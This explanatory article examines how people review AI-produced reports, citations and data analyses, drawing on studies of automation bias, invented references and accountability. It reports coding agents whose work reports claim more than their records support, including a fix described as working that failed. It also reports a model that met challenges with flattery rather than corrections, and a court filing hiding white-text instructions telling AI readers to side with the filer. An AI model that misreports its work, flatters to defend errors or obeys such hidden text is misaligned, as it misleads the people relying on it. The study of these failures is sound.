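# How human reviewers check the sources behind AI-generated work, and who is accountable when they rely on summaries

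## From an AI draft to an approved decision

Organisations increasingly have AI systems draft reports, analyse data, write software and prepare safety assessments, and then ask a person to review the result before anyone acts on it. AI-produced work means any report, analysis, specification, proof or piece of code of which an AI system wrote a substantial part. Approval is the recorded act by which a named person lets others use that work, publish it or act on it. Approval can have serious consequences. RNZ's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026) describes a $435,000 staffing review in Wellington, New Zealand, by the consultancy Deloitte, which overstated staffing costs by $21.5 million. The mayor said that AI had written "large chunks" of the review, while Deloitte stood by it and said that a human has to sign off any findings.

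The person who approves AI-generated work often reads a short account of it without opening the material it is based on. This practice is most advanced in software development. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand a task to a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own) and then decide what to accept from the agent's written report of what it did. How much the approver can find out and who is accountable if the work is wrong both depend on what happened between the original evidence and the approval.

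### The chain from source to decision

In this invented example, a city's transport department hires a consultancy to report on whether to replace a bus depot. The consultancy's AI system drafts the report from a folder of documents. The report contains 40 statements that cite a source, and the executive summary includes 6 of them. Three of the 40 are wrong, meaning that anyone who opened the cited source would see that it does not support the statement. A manager at the consultancy reviews and approves the report, and the department's director then decides whether to replace the depot. The numbers are assumptions chosen to be easy to work with, not an estimate of how often AI-produced reports go wrong.

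The chain in this case, and in most others, runs as follows:

underlying source → AI-produced work → summary → reviewer → approval → decision

An underlying source is the document, dataset, transcript, code or test result on which a statement rests. A draft takes a sentence or figure from the source, usually with a reference, but tends to omit conditions such as the year of the data, the people a survey left out, or the "may" in front of the finding. AI drafting adds the risk that the cited source does not exist. Systems that write from a fixed set of documents reduce this risk and make the reviewer's task smaller. As *Verified, not generated* (2026) points out, the reviewer can then test the text against known sources instead of facing an open-ended range of claims, although such systems still produce some statements with no basis in the documents.

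Even a reviewer who has the right file may not see everything the AI system processed. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes a Connecticut case in which a man representing himself hid tiny white text on the white background of his court filings. Most of it instructed any AI system that read the filings to agree with him. A clerk who opened the file would have seen an ordinary document. The trick had no effect because the court was not using AI to decide the filing.

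The next step is the summary, a shorter account, written by a person or an AI, that a reviewer reads instead of the full work or its sources. It gives the conclusions and a few of the facts behind them. A reviewer who reads only the summary misses whatever it leaves out, often including the references, and then has to search the body of the report to find the source of a statement. A summary can also introduce errors. Yang and colleagues annotated 435 of the agents' work reports from a random sample of coding sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. Some of these claims went further than the evidence but may have been true, so the figure does not mean that over a third of the work had failed. Still, a developer who accepts work based on the report is often relying on at least one unsupported statement.

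Reviewers often receive a document without information about its history, including whether anyone has already checked it. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports a workplace survey in which 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as shifting work to recipients, who had to verify or redo what a colleague had sent. One complained of polished drafts where "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". These complaints do not measure how many errors got through. At the consultancy, the same problem could arise because the manager may assume that the analyst who ran the AI system has opened the sources, while the analyst assumes that the manager will.

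More detail is lost at approval. The manager knows that she opened some of the sources, skimmed others and had doubts about one table, but she may record only her name and the date. In US drug regulation, eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations* requires somewhat more. A signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Stating the meaning is useful because people commit to different things when they sign as author and as reviewer, but it still doesn't show which sources the signer looked at.

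The final step, from approval to decision, can undo a good review. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented legal authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version, but the uncorrected draft still reached the court. A less obvious problem arises when the decision-maker assumes that an approval covered more than it did. The transport director sees an approved report and has no reason to suppose that the approval covers only some of its statements.

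### Three acts that go by the name of human review

Hopkins, whose background is in operational risk and investigations, objects that "human review" in a risk register shows only that somebody was involved. Auditors resolved a similar ambiguity long ago by giving different procedures different names. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, distinguishes between analytical procedures (studying plausible relationships among data), inspection of records, recalculation (checking the arithmetic), and reperformance (independently carrying out a procedure again). Reviewers of AI-produced work have roughly the same options. They can read for plausibility, check the sources, or redo the work.

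Reading for plausibility means holding the text up against itself and against what the reader already knows. It brings out contradictions between pages, figures that are off by a factor of a hundred, and claims that a specialist knows to be false. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) gives examples from students judging AI suggestions on their writing. In *Think Before You Accept*, one student rejected a theory partly because the name of the journal sounded made up, others rejected suggestions that contradicted what they had learned, and some withheld acceptance until they could read more. All of these are sensible reactions, and all of them depend on the error looking like an error. Language models are very good at producing text that looks right. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of an AI company, calls them "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more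 confidently than ever*. If one of the three wrong statements in the depot report puts the yearly repair bill at 1.2 million where the source has 2.1 million, the manager can read the page five times without noticing, unless she happens to know the bill. (An auditor's analytical procedure is stricter than this kind of reading, because the auditor also has to investigate significant differences from the expected amounts.)

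To check a source, a reviewer opens it and compares it with the statement that relies on it. This reveals invented references, miscopied figures, altered quotations, missing conditions and claims stronger than their evidence. Hopkins gives the example of *Arbuckle v Tanner*, where AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber. Opposing counsel obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and contacted the transcriber, who had neither transcribed nor certified the documents. Rereading the filed transcript would have revealed little of this, because a sentence with a wrong word in it usually still reads normally.

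The strength of a check depends on what the reviewer opens. The PCAOB standard generally ranks evidence that auditors obtain directly above evidence they obtain indirectly, and original documents above copies and converted versions. By the same reasoning, a quotation that an AI system has pasted into an appendix is a weak substitute for the document it came from, and asking the system whether its statement is correct is weaker still. Under the standard, auditors cannot rest a conclusion on inquiries to company staff alone, and an AI system's answers may be less reliable than those of staff. Axios describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group professionals challenged what they took to be mistakes in AI output, and the model responded with more persuasion, including flattery, when it should have corrected the output.

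Checking a report's statements against their sources misses two kinds of problem. A statement may perfectly match a source that is itself mistaken or out of date. The report may also omit a document it should have included, and a reviewer who works back from its statements to the sources will never come across that document. To find what is missing, somebody has to start with the sources. Auditors treat the two directions as separate matters, and the PCAOB standard lists the existence of recorded items separately from the completeness of the record.

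Redoing the work means repeating it from the sources without relying on the AI's answer: recalculating the total, running the code, or doing a second analysis. It can reveal errors of method that a comparison of sentences with documents would miss. In one of the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, a user had complained of missing database tables. The agent added calls to create them and reported that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program used them. The new calls were in the code, so a quick comparison of the report with the code would have found no problem. But when the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared. The routine that the calls relied on discarded any block of database commands that began with a comment, and every block did. A very attentive programmer might have noticed this by reading the code, but the user only had to run the program to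 see that the fix had failed.

Redoing the work can still repeat a mistake if the second attempt uses the same bad data or the same assumption. It also takes a lot of time. Hopkins imagines a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but whose output takes an experienced colleague fifteen minutes to check, and concedes that nobody can rebuild every document from first principles. A reviewer will probably redo one or two calculations, check some sources and read the rest, so the same signature will cover statements that have had different amounts of scrutiny.

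### Automation bias

How much scrutiny a statement gets also depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The idea comes from research on aviation and other automated systems, where psychologists noticed that decision aids meant to reduce human error also introduced new kinds of error. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center on work with Kathleen Mosier, distinguishes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, from commission errors, in which people follow the aid even though other information contradicts it, or without checking that information. In one experiment, 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid. Those students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always right. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six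 events for which the aid gave no prompt, while students without an aid missed 0.18. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six directives that the gauges or the map contradicted. Yet they did better over the whole task, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84. It is hard to argue people out of the bias because relying on the aid helps most of the time. In a second experiment, neither a second crew member, nor an instruction that students must verify, nor the word "Verify" on the screen made a measurable difference. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

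The students' rates will not carry over to a manager with an afternoon to read a report, because the students were also tracking a moving target with a joystick. But the students had an easier check to make. Their gauges were on the same screen, while checking a source in the depot report means finding a document and then the right page in it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives attention the central role in the effect. Later research summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) found the bias in people with only one task to do, and found that it grew with the complexity of verification. The 2026 paper also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7%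 of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so expertise helped, but they still did worse with a wrong suggestion than inexperienced readers did with a right one.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Tool makers seem to know little about automation bias in their own products, since *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test whether users of systems with built-in human validation trust the output unchecked. On accountability, Axios mentions a March 2026 paper in which service workers' main reason for not validating AI-generated content was that no one was paying attention to the errors.

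### What "accountable" means

If the depot decision goes badly, people who ask who is accountable may mean different things. OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* distinguishes between responsibility, liability and accountability. Responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome. Liability generally refers to adverse legal implications of what a person or organisation did or failed to do. Accountability, in the OECD's usage, is an expectation that guides conduct and allows people to explain the reasons for their decisions. The OECD adds that the meanings of these words vary across languages and cultures, and that responsibility can also have a moral sense. The longer terms "causal responsibility", "legal liability" and "duty to explain" are therefore safer.

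Suppose that one of the three wrong statements tipped the director towards replacing the depot. Causal responsibility is then widely shared. The AI system generated the statement, the analyst chose the documents, the manager let the statement through, and the director read only the executive summary. If any one of them had acted differently, the decision might have been different. Legal liability is usually narrower and depends on other things, such as the contract between the city and the consultancy, the rules of a profession or the duties of a company's directors. A firm can be liable even if its staff never noticed the statement, while some legal systems protect decision-makers who plainly contributed but reasonably relied on information from others. This protection is known as a reliance defence.

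The director may have to explain the decision to the city council even if the new depot is a success. Saying "the report recommended it" explains the decision only if somebody can show what the recommendation was based on. The Alan Turing Institute places this duty on the people who create and use an AI system. It asks for a continuous chain of human responsibility, and it pairs answerability, which means giving reasons, with auditability. The OECD likewise asks for traceability of datasets, processes and decisions, so that people can analyse an AI system's outputs and respond to inquiries. For a single statement in the depot report, that means provenance, a record of where the statement came from and what anyone did to it afterwards. Without that record, the manager can truthfully tell the council that she reviewed the report but may be unable to say whether she opened the source for the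 repair bill.

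## Checking the citations in AI-written reports

The manager at the consultancy could settle the question of the repair bill by opening the accounts that the report cites. But people say "I checked the citations" about very different amounts of work. One reviewer may have confirmed that a document with the right title exists, while another has read the relevant pages and thought about whether they justify the recommendation. A source check can ask four separate questions:

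1. Does the source exist?
2. Is it the source that the citation names?
3. Does it contain the statement or figure in the report?
4. Does it support the conclusion that the report draws?

The questions get slower to answer as the list goes on, and a citation can pass one and fail the next.

### How a citation can pass one question and fail the next

A paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, cited an article on "adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson. For *GHOSTCITE*, a study of references in computer science, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched the major bibliographic databases and found no such article. Lawyers have also cited invented cases in court filings. Confirming that a paper doesn't exist can take a while. To check another reference, to a paper supposedly given at a 2021 conference, the researchers went through the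 complete proceedings and confirmed that it wasn't there. A search result doesn't always prove that a paper exists. Google Scholar has an entry for one article on detecting tampered computer chips because other papers cite it, but its volume and page numbers don't match the journal's records, and the researchers could not find its text.

A citation can also lead to a real document under the wrong name. Sixteen of the papers that Xu and colleagues examined cite "AugMix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". The paper exists, but its title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". The mistake may come from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, which returned the wrong title. This mistake is probably harmless, since a reader can still find the paper. A similar mistake in the depot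 report could matter more. If the citation names the 2024 maintenance accounts but the link opens the 2022 accounts, the reviewer will see a real document with the wrong figures.

Suppose the link opens the right accounts. The miscopied repair bill passes the first two questions, because the source exists and is the one named, but fails the third, because the accounts do not contain that figure.

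The hardest errors to spot are those where the source contains the statement but doesn't support the conclusion. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked people in which year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Chatbots sometimes answer 2000, because Estonia created a legal basis for internet access that year. But Estonia did not frame this as a human right, and the researchers took the correct answer to be 2009, when France recognised it as one. A reviewer who only checked that the source contained "Estonia", "internet access" and "2000" would have approved the wrong answer. Similarly, accounts that record a repair bill of 2.1 million do not show that a new depot would be cheaper.

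Software can do part of the work, mostly for the first two questions. Xu and colleagues wrote a program that compares the titles in reference lists with bibliographic databases and web searches, and ran it on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences. It flagged 2,530 references, which a team of 16 people spent about a month checking by hand. Just over half (1,301) were genuine, and another 490 pointed to websites, code and other non-academic material. The remaining 739 were invalid, including 603 that the team could not trace to any real publication. Of all the papers, 1.07% had at least one invalid reference. The rate was 1.61% in 2025, compared with an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. This rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, but the data cannot show that the tools caused it.

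These percentages are low, but they cover only references that do not exist or have the wrong title. A real paper cited for a false claim would have passed the program's check. A client who hears that a consultancy has run its references through a checker should therefore ask whether anyone has read them.

### How often people open the sources

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) is the most direct study of whether people check chatbots' citations. Twelve undergraduates put questions to nine chatbots and evaluated the accuracy of the answers. The researchers gave no instructions about references and recorded when the students hovered over one or clicked on it. Both rates were below 25% on every platform and highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction with the answers was mostly above 4 out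 of 5. Hovering usually brings up a title or a short preview, which might help a reader judge whether the source exists and is relevant, but checking that it contains the cited statement generally takes a click. Twelve students are too few to support a ranking of the platforms, and mouse activity doesn't show everything a person looks at. But these students had been asked to judge accuracy, so one might have expected them to click more than usual.

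People who are not taking part in a test click even less. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of web browsing by a panel of 900 US adults for the Pew Research Center. About 18% of their searches in March 2025 produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary at the top of the results. Only 1% of visits to those pages led to a click on a source cited in the summary. People also clicked on ordinary results less often when there was a summary (8% of visits against 15%). The researchers collected the result pages in April, so some summaries may have differed from what people saw in March. They also counted clicks on only the first three cited sources, but the true rate is still very unlikely to be high.

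Many searches are for things that don't matter much, so it doesn't follow that 99% of these readers neglected a duty. A person who wants to know how long to boil an egg, for example, has no reason to read three sources about it.

In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions using a chatbot that was wrong half the time. A button next to the chatbot opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited. Over the whole experiment, 28% of participants never opened a page, and on any single question 36% to 38% did not. The researchers reported that only 13% consulted no source at all, which seems to contradict the result above, but they counted a message to the chatbot as consulting a source.

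Of the pages they opened that were not AI tools, only 1% were links the chatbot had supplied. People checked the answer by running their own searches and almost never checked the citation. This is a good method for a trivia question, and arguably better than checking the citation, since it doesn't depend on the chatbot's choice of sources. It works less well for a report to a client. A web search might show that the city's repair costs are about 2 million, but the manager would still have to open the document in footnote 12 to see whether it contains that figure.

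People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate than the others, but people who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants had fixed on the chatbot's answer and treated a single page that agreed with it as confirmation. Checking was also largely a matter of habit. On ordinary web pages, 82 people looked something up for all six questions and 63 for none, and whether the chatbot was right made no measurable difference to who checked. The sample probably leans towards careful people, because most of those who started the survey left when they learned they had to install an extension.

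People report more checking in surveys than their recorded behaviour shows. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and 94.7% said they verified responses at least some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap in a survey of 94 researchers. In that survey, 86.7% reported verifying references, yet 39 of the 94 admitted to copying ready-formatted reference entries without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 had cited papers that an AI suggested without reading them. Among the 30 who answered as peer reviewers, 76.7% did not check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake one in a submission.

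The students and web users had no client, owed no duty to anyone, and were not going to sign the result. Professional reviewers are paid for their time and have reputations to lose, so the rates of 1% or 12% are probably too low for consultants or auditors. They are better evidence of what people do by default when nobody has told them to check.

Academic reviewers are a closer comparison, because they assess work that others will rely on. But 30 people is a small sample, and the researchers recruited through social media and direct emails, so the respondents may not be typical. Peer reviewers are also usually unpaid, and they don't see checking references as their job. In the survey, 91.5% of respondents said that authors bear the main responsibility for accurate citations, and 3.2% said reviewers. A consultancy manager can't pass on that responsibility so easily, since her firm is the author,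 but she may be just as short of time. Xu and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect a peer reviewer to verify the 30 to 50 references in a typical paper, and a long consultancy report can have well over a hundred.

### Whether showing sources reduces misplaced reliance

Showing sources can make matters worse, because people rarely check them and may trust an answer more even when its citations are irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot anything they liked and rate how far they trusted the replies, which had zero, one or five citations. For part of the group, the researchers replaced the citations with links drawn at random from other participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about tax. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the citations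 were random, although relevant citations raised trust more. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, and those who checked reported less trust. Doubtful people may check more, or people may become doubtful when they see an irrelevant link.

In a review, whether people accept wrong answers matters more than how much they trust the AI. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether people do this by asking 308 participants difficult factual questions after showing them an AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, 78% of participants agreed with it. Adding three real, relevant sources lowered this to 68% and raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 73%. Explanations increased agreement with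 both right and wrong answers. When the AI gave both an explanation and sources, 77% accepted the wrong answer, so the explanation offset most of the reduction from adding sources.

Participants in that experiment clicked on a source in only 22% to 28% of tasks. *Show me the evidence* (2026) therefore suggests that the benefit may have come more from the credibility of the linked sites than from their contents. That can't be the whole explanation, because credibility alone should have made people more willing to accept the wrong answers too. It seems more likely that a minority opened the sources, saw a conflict and changed their minds. In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected the AI's answer when the sources contradicted it. Checking sources only helps if the sources are good. Kim and colleagues had examined theirs and found them generally accurate, but a reviewer can't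 assume the same about the references in an AI draft. Even with good sources one click away, about two-thirds of participants still accepted the wrong answer.

Where the evidence appears may matter as much as whether it is there. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made claims about a dataset and linked each one to the analysis steps behind it, which opened in a floating window. Participants judged incorrect claims to be less accurate when they had these links than when they had program code or no explanation. The paper suggests that the steps and results in the window were easier to get at than the code. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed asked for something similar, with the exact source passage shown next to the claim. This would make it much quicker to check whether a source contains a statement, as long as the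 software copies the passage from the document instead of having the AI reproduce it from memory.

Signs that only suggest an answer is reliable, such as source icons, appear to have little effect on readers. In October 2026, Warren and colleagues reported an experiment in which 5,151 US adults each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about gardening, physics or medicine. Some screenshots had source icons under the answer, some had a confidence rating, some had both and some had neither. The differences between these versions were small, and no two differed reliably in how accurate people thought the answer was. Effects on trust disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. The most worrying result is that people rated incorrect answers almost as accurate as correct ones (3.63 and 3.78 on a five-point scale), although the incorrect ones included advice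 to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose of a blood pressure drug five times too high. The screenshots had no working links, so the experiment measured first impressions and cannot show what would happen if people opened the sources.

All these participants were members of the public. The best evidence on professionals comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), which studied 46 physicians in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its citations, judged whether each cited source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

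The AI was right more often when doctors found support for its answer in the sources it cited. On questions that three doctors had rated, it was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found at least one supporting source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But checking the citations could mislead doctors when the AI was wrong and a source seemed to back it up. In 48 cases, a doctor began with the right answer and the AI offered a wrong one. Doctors who saw no support in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who saw support kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

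The numbers are small, and the doctors were not randomly assigned to see convincing or unconvincing citations. A doctor who was already wavering may have read the source more generously. Still, the result is hard to dismiss because these doctors had the expertise and looked at the evidence. A passage can be real, correctly attributed and accurately quoted but still concern a slightly different disease or patient. A reviewer who only confirms that the source contains the statement may come away more confident in a wrong conclusion than if she had never looked.

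### Three published reports

Several reports were published in 2025 without anyone checking their citations. Deloitte's Australian firm charged about A$440,000 to review the system the government uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the review in July. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on welfare law, then noticed that it credited a colleague, the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book that he had never heard of and that lay outside her field. The book and several academic papers in the references did not exist, and the report also included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

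A search of a library catalogue would have exposed the fake book. The quotation was harder to check because the court case was real. A reviewer had to look for the quoted words in the judgment, not just confirm that the case existed.

In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model. It also agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The firm said it had resolved the matter with its client, and the department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Rudge objected that the new version replaced some invented references with several real ones, which suggested that the original claims had never been based on any particular source. This objection is serious, because readers have good reason to ask where a claim came from if its wording stays the same while the evidence for it is replaced.

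A similar problem came to light in Canada in November 2025, when *The Independent*, a local news outlet, found that a Deloitte report cited research papers that do not exist. The province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid nearly C$1.6 million for the report, a plan to staff its health service. One of the invented papers carried the name of Gail Tomblin Murphy, a real nursing researcher, who confirmed that it did not exist. Fake references with real names are hard to catch by reading, but searching for the title or emailing the supposed author would have been enough. Deloitte Canada said that it stood by its recommendations and would correct a small number of citations. It also said that AI had not written the report and had only supported some of the research citations. But if staff wrote the claims first and then used AI to find references for them, the claims were not based on those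 references.

Governments have made the same mistakes in their own documents. In May 2025 the White House published a report on children's health from its Make America Healthy Again commission, and the news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the cited sources did not exist. The report also credited a paper on teenagers' mental health to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who had not written it. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version.

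Some of the other errors involved real research, and formatting could not explain them. The report cited one study as evidence about screens and sleep in children. Mariana Figueiro, one of the study's authors, said that the participants were college students and that the citation named the wrong journal. The report also cited a research review to support the claim that therapy works better than psychiatric medication, but Joanne McKenzie, one of the review's authors, said it did not cover psychotherapy. A program that tests only whether references exist would have passed both citations.

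## Checking AI-produced data analyses

Many figures in a report don't appear in any source, because somebody calculated them. Suppose the depot report says that repairs cost 14,000 per bus per year and cites the maintenance accounts. The manager opens the accounts and finds thousands of invoices, but not the number 14,000. To check it, she has to trace how the AI system calculated the average from the invoices.

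### What lies beneath a figure

A calculated figure usually rests on five layers. The raw data are the invoices as the garages recorded them. The AI system selects some of these, for example everything from 2024 labelled "repair". It then writes code to add up the costs and divide the total by the number of buses. The code produces intermediate tables, such as a list with one row per bus. Finally, the AI system interprets the result by calling it "the cost of repairs per bus" and perhaps adding that this is high for a fleet of that age.

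An error in any layer can produce a figure that looks reasonable. If the selection leaves out invoices labelled "accident repair", the code will still run, but the average will be too low.

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, collected real mistakes by Code Interpreter, a 2023 feature of ChatGPT that wrote and ran its own analysis code. Five of them show what can go wrong at each layer:

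| Layer | Type of error | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Misreading what a column means | Took a column headed "2021" for each hotel's rank in that year, when it was only a marker |
| Selection | Leaving out relevant rows | Looked for Nivea products and missed the brand "Nivea Men" |
| Code | Using the wrong operation | Found the lowest fare at each time of day instead of the lowest average fare |
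| Intermediate tables | Miscounting what a row stands for | Counted each booking as a separate flight |
| Interpretation | Answering a different question | Gave the number of units returned when the analyst wanted the number of different products |

The researchers chose questions that the AI had got wrong, so the table doesn't show how often such errors occur. Newer models write much better code, but some of these mistakes come from short requests that can mean two things. Gu and colleagues expect those mistakes to persist however good the model is. For example, "How many items were returned?" could be about units or products, and only the person asking knows which.

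### Starting from the procedure or from the data

Gu and colleagues then watched 22 analysts at a large software company check analyses like these. In the scenario, an intern had asked the AI a question and wasn't sure whether the answer was right. The analysts had a full description of what the intern needed to find out, the AI's explanation, its code, the original data and the intermediate tables. They carried out 52 checks in total, 39 of them on analyses with an error.

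In 41 of the 52 checks, analysts started from the procedure, reading the explanation and the code to see what the AI had done. Less often, they started from the data, looking through the tables to see whether the numbers made sense. But on 17 of the 31 occasions when analysts had noticed a problem and not yet reached a verdict, they went on to look mainly at the data.

One data scientist used both approaches to check a list of the five top-rated Nivea products. They began with the AI's steps, then saw that the list included products with lower ratings even though more than five products in the original data had a rating of 5. They traced the list back through the intermediate tables and the code, and noticed that the data also contained the brand "Nivea Men", which the AI had left out. Reading the code alone might not have revealed the error, because a reader would expect to find a filter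 for "Nivea" there.

Checking the original data doesn't always reveal an error. A program manager checked the number of returned items by hand in the original data, but used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. The result matched, so the manager accepted it, although the AI had counted units instead of products. A technology strategist with no experience of Python, the language of the AI's code, checked another analysis more safely. They first worked out how they would have answered the question in SQL, a database language they knew, and then compared those steps with the AI's. The check is much better if reviewers decide what they expect before reading the AI's account.

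Gu and colleagues list the steps of every check but don't report how many verdicts were right. A count from that list shows that analysts noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 flawed analyses. They also raised a concern about 6 of the 13 analyses that had no error. The problem they noticed in a flawed analysis may not always have been the actual mistake, so they may have caught fewer than 28 errors.

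The type of error seems to have mattered a lot. Analysts noticed a problem in all 8 checks where the AI had overlooked relevant data, as with the Nivea products. They noticed one in only 7 of the 15 checks where the AI had calculated something slightly different from what the intern needed: units instead of products, lowest fares instead of lowest average fares, or percentages of the wrong total. A finance manager wanted to see whether the percentages added up to 100, which is a sensible test. They did, because the AI had divided by the same wrong total throughout, and the manager noticed no problem. These groups are small, and someone else might sort the errors differently.

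It helped when the AI stated its assumptions. In the hotel analysis, the AI wrote that it was "assuming" the 2021 column gave the hotel's rank that year, and five of the six analysts who checked that analysis noticed a problem.

The analysts worked under better conditions than most reviewers. They had just done a practice task with a deliberate error, so they knew the AI could be wrong. The researchers had also prepared intermediate tables for every major step, which a consultancy manager may have to ask for. But the analysts were seeing the data for the first time, and someone who works with bus invoices every day would spot some errors much faster.

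### Which errors people catch in a table

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a simpler check on many more people. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, for example from business travel.) The researchers, not an AI, wrote the statements and included the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same task in earlier work. Each participant saw ten tables, but the researchers scored only the last seven, four of which came with a wrong value.

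Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of errors where the value came from the wrong cell of the table and so belonged to another year or another type of emissions. But they caught only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions, such as the rule that a value had to cover the whole company, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Participants also rejected a correct value when they didn't understand the definitions. Only 21% gave the right answer for a table from BlackBerry, where they needed to know the difference between two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity.

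Most of these participants would have caught an error like the two swapped digits in the depot report's repair bill if they had the accounts in front of them. They would have found it much harder to notice that the accounts count new tyres as repairs while the figures for other cities do not. The analysts in the earlier study had similar trouble with figures that were correct but answered the wrong question. A reviewer can catch many copying errors by comparing numbers cell by cell, but to catch errors of definition she also has to know what each number is supposed to measure.

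People's attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of how well they did. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI. Those with a favourable view of it missed more errors, which is consistent with automation bias. The sceptics wrongly rejected more correct values but were more accurate overall. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. Still, Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, may miss errors when they evaluate AI systems. The same could be true of a manager who pushed for her firm to buy the system.

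Offering a bonus made no difference. Half of the participants could earn an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely to change anyone's behaviour, or people may already have been trying hard but not understood the harder tables. It also made no difference whether the first three values people saw were all correct or all incorrect.

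The researchers also required half of the participants, chosen at random, to type in the right value whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants made fewer corrections and missed more errors, presumably because objecting took more work. They also raised fewer false alarms about correct values, and their overall accuracy did not fall. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared once the researchers accounted for other factors. The abstract mentions only the drop in corrections and the rise in missed errors, so someone who read no further would conclude that the requirement makes reviews worse.

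Whether such a requirement is a good idea depends on how common errors are and how much worse it is to miss one than to raise a false alarm. More than half of the scored values in the experiment were wrong, but only 3 of the 40 statements in the depot report are, so the manager has 37 opportunities to raise a false alarm and 3 to miss an error. If she has to find the right figure every time she objects, her overall accuracy could go up even as she lets through the one error that decides whether the city builds a new depot. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge whether a value is wrong and another find the right one.

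### When an AI agent runs the whole study

In both of these experiments, the reviewer had a single answer to check. AI agents can now carry out an entire study, from choosing a method to running the experiments and writing the paper. The reviewer of such a study also has to consider whether the agent ran analyses that it left out.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a better technique for training language models. Each had 3,000 hours on the specialised chips used to train AI. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, and Fable 5's achieved none.

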